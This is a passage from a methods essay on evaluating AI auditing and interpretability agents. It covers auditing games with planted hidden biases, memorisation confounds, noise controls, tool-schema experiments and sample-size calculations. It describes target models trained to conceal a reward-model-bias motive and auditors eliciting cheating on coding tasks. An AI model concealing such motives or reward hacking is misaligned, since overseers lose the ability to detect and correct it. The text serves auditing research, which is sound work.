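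The two results are compatible. The target in the auditing game doesn't reveal its motive in conversation, so a description that mentions "reward model biases" gives the agent new information. In a CHIVE case, the predictor can usually read the cause in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations that look out of place, and that an agent can find a planted behaviour by looking for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation.

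A tool's uplift depends on how much the agent can learn without it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on models with planted clinical biases. Auditors without interpretability tools did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). A tool has little to add when a target's written reasoning already reveals the bias, so a test with many such targets will understate the tool's value for targets whose reasoning does not reveal it.

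The auditing game also had conditions that a real audit might lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the target's internals, because the old rules undervalued reports that relied on it. The change was reasonable, but it shows that a grading rule can favour one tool over another. To check the new rules, they graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader until its grades matched theirs, and kept it fixed for all runs.

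Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of ideas, which CHIVE doesn't test directly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took four case studies in which the autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples. The researchers tested only four cases and knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced the guesses. Even so, anyone who credits a tool with an idea should first check whether a model without the tool comes up with it.

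### Interactive calls or all the evidence at once

An agent may benefit from evidence without having to request it step by step. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent that designs its own experiments with a one-shot system that gets the results of preset experiments in one prompt. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.1 and had to explain what each part of a known circuit does.

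The researchers used six circuits from published studies, ranging in size from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. Two of the circuits perform the Mary-and-John task in different models. The agent had four tools: the logit lens, activation patching, a display of which tokens an attention head attends to from a given token, and a numbered list of a prompt's tokens.

The agent starts with logit-lens and attention results for ten prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests experiments, including some on prompts it has written. It averaged 14.2 calls in 4.5 rounds per component. The one-shot system received tool results on ten prompts, with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts for patching. GPT-5 then matched each system's description of a component to one of the roles in the original study.

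The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, with no consistent gain across the six circuits. The test may have hidden a benefit because both systems began with much of the same evidence, and because GPT-5 chose from only two to seven published roles per circuit, so a vague description could match as well as a precise one. For example, the agent tried sentences about companies as well as people and concluded that one head in GPT-2 small works only for human names, but the grading gave no credit for this extra finding. Researchers could reward such findings by scoring how well a description predicts a head's behaviour on new prompts.

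The published roles aren't always right either. Earlier research described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent graded against the published label would lose marks for rejecting it, even though that answer is defensible.

The researchers also tried a measure that doesn't use published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads in five of the circuits, then scored each system's groups from −1 to 1. A score is higher when heads resemble others in their group more than heads outside it. The agent's groups scored higher on average in two circuits and the one-shot system's in three, but most of the differences were smaller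 than the variation between runs.

Interactive calls therefore won't necessarily beat a well-chosen batch of results, at least for explaining components that researchers have already identified. They may help the agent more when the useful experiments are hard to predict, but this test doesn't show that.

### Circuits the agent may remember

Both systems could also have scored well without good tools. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the roles and many of the head numbers without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit.

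The transcripts would not have revealed this. During its analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and neither system reproduced the published results perfectly. When asked about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the research, but it often described a similar mechanism after seeing one example prompt.

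Memory can make any interface look good and hide the differences between interfaces. Suppose an agent remembers the roles of 60% of the components. Of the rest, it explains 30% correctly with a poor interface and 50% with a good one. Its overall scores are then

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

The poor interface looks respectable, and a 20-point advantage on unfamiliar components shrinks to 8 points.

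Researchers can keep an agent from answering from memory by testing it on material that can't have been in its training data. HYVE uses small transformers whose roles researchers know by construction, and CHIVE can generate new claims from any set of conversations. Researchers can also choose an agent that has no knowledge of the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. Researchers should also run the agent with no tools and no results to measure how well it scores from memory and guessing alone.

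### Real output or scrambled output

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude used the evidence by mixing noise into it:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The scrambled result contains the same numbers in a random order. At α = 0 the agent sees the real result, and at α = 1 it sees pure noise. The researchers ran both systems on the Mary-and-John circuit at seven noise levels, three times each.

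Accuracy barely changed until α reached 0.7, then fell substantially for both systems. If Claude had only recited the published roles, its accuracy would have stayed the same at every α, so the fall shows that it relied on the tools' output. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the real pattern in the noise.

If the software scrambles each result differently, the agent could find the pattern by averaging over many prompts. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the correct name in a 15-token prompt. At α = 0.7, that name keeps 0.3 × 90% = 27%, while the scrambled part usually puts 63% on some other token, so a single result would mislead the agent. But the false peak moves from prompt to prompt, so on average the correct name gets about 32% of the attention and any other token about 5%. At α = 0.9, the averages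 are about 15% and 6%, and the difference is much harder to spot in ten prompts.

A tougher control would return real results from a different component, because they look plausible but contain no information about the right answer. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) used a control of this kind. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents and could cite evidence from the internals of Gemma-2 2B, such as SAE labels and logit-lens results. In the control, this evidence came from a different passage.

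| | Matching evidence | Evidence from another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per report | 10.13 | 9.65 |
| Share of available SAE labels cited | 93.2% | 95.9% |

The model cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence. Human reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. The model could still read the passage, so it didn't need the evidence to get the policy right. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A more capable model might notice the mismatch, but frequent tool calls or citations don't prove that a tool's output shaped the answer.

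The text that comes with a tool can also account for much of its measured benefit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, auditors tried to get other models to cheat on coding tasks. When the auditors could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the cheating score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. Their instructions also included the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied the abstract without the transcripts. A test that only compared auditors given both with auditors given neither would have overstated the effect of the transcripts.

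### A test of two tool schemas

AuditBench's raw text-completion tool is a good candidate for a test that changes only the schema. Agents with this tool succeeded in about 35% of runs but usually didn't call it, so a researcher could test whether a better description raises the success rate. The wording below is invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Name and argument | `complete_text(text)` | `complete_text(text)` |
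| Description | "Continues a text with no chat formatting." | "Continues a text with no chat formatting. Can bring out information that the model withholds in chat. Try at least 20 varied openings." |
| Software behind the tool | Same | Same |

The agent model, its other instructions, the token budget, the targets and the grader should stay the same. The researcher should write both descriptions using a separate set of development targets, run the versions in random order and hide the version from the grader. A third group of runs should use version B with completions from a different target, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the evidence.

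The software should also log every call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this and advises removing tasks that the agent completes without using the tool, since both groups then get the same treatment. A schema test should keep every run, though, because a good description may work by getting the agent to call the tool. In other tests, removing tasks after a pilot is safer than removing them after seeing the main results, since agents may skip a tool mostly on easy tasks.

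#### How many runs

The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 35% to 45%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.01 ≈ 373

The two versions therefore need 746 runs in total, or about 19 million written tokens at AuditBench's 25,000 per run. Detecting a 5-point rise would take nearly four times as many runs. With 20 runs per version, a researcher would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the 10-point rise.

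The researcher may need fewer runs by pairing them, so that each pair tests both versions on the same task and only the pairs with different outcomes count. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact test needs at least six such pairs, all favouring the same version. If the versions were equally good, six out of six would happen 2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1% of the time, while five out of five would happen 6.3% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. If d is the share of pairs with different outcomes, the number of pairs needed to detect the 10-point rise is approximately

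(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.01))² / 0.01

| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (version B never does worse) | 77 |
| 25% | 194 |
| 48.5% (the paired runs are unrelated) | 378 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pairing reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons. The reduction may be smaller for agents, because two runs on the same target can end differently even with identical schemas.

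#### How many targets

All these figures assume that the researcher only wants to know about the targets in the test. To generalise to new targets, the test also has to allow for a description that helps on some targets and hurts on others. If T is the number of targets, m is the number of runs per version on each target, and s is the standard deviation of the true gain across targets, then the variance of the measured gain is roughly

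s²/T + 0.475/(T × m)

To detect a 10-point gain, the variance of the estimated gain must be no more than (0.10/2.8)² ≈ 0.00128. Suppose s, the standard deviation of the tool's effect across behaviours, is 20 points, which is plausible since Petri helped with some AuditBench behaviours and hurt with others.

| Targets | Runs per target | Runs per version | Variance | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
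| 24 | 16 | 384 | 0.00290 | No |
| 24 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.00167 | No |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 0.00124 | Yes |
| 125 | 4 | 500 | 0.00127 | Yes |

With 24 targets, no number of repeated runs meets the requirement. AuditBench's 16 runs on each of 56 models just meet it, though the models share 14 behaviours and so aren't fully independent. Using 125 targets would take far fewer runs, but someone would have to build the extra ones.

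Repeating a whole benchmark shows how much scores vary between runs, but not how the result would change with a different set of targets. For variation between runs alone, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement when the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

Running each of the 56 targets 16 times in each of the three groups takes 2,688 runs. The researcher should fix that number in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference looks convincing raises the chance of a false positive. The table shows how to interpret some possible results.

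| Version A | Version B | Version B with another target's completions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45% | 35% | The description led the agent to use the tool, and the real completions helped |
| 35% | 45% | 45% | The wording helped by itself, perhaps by making the agent more persistent |
| 35% | 35%, with more calls | 35% | The agent used the tool more but still didn't benefit from what it returned |
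| 35% | 35%, with no more calls | 35% | The description didn't change what the agent did |
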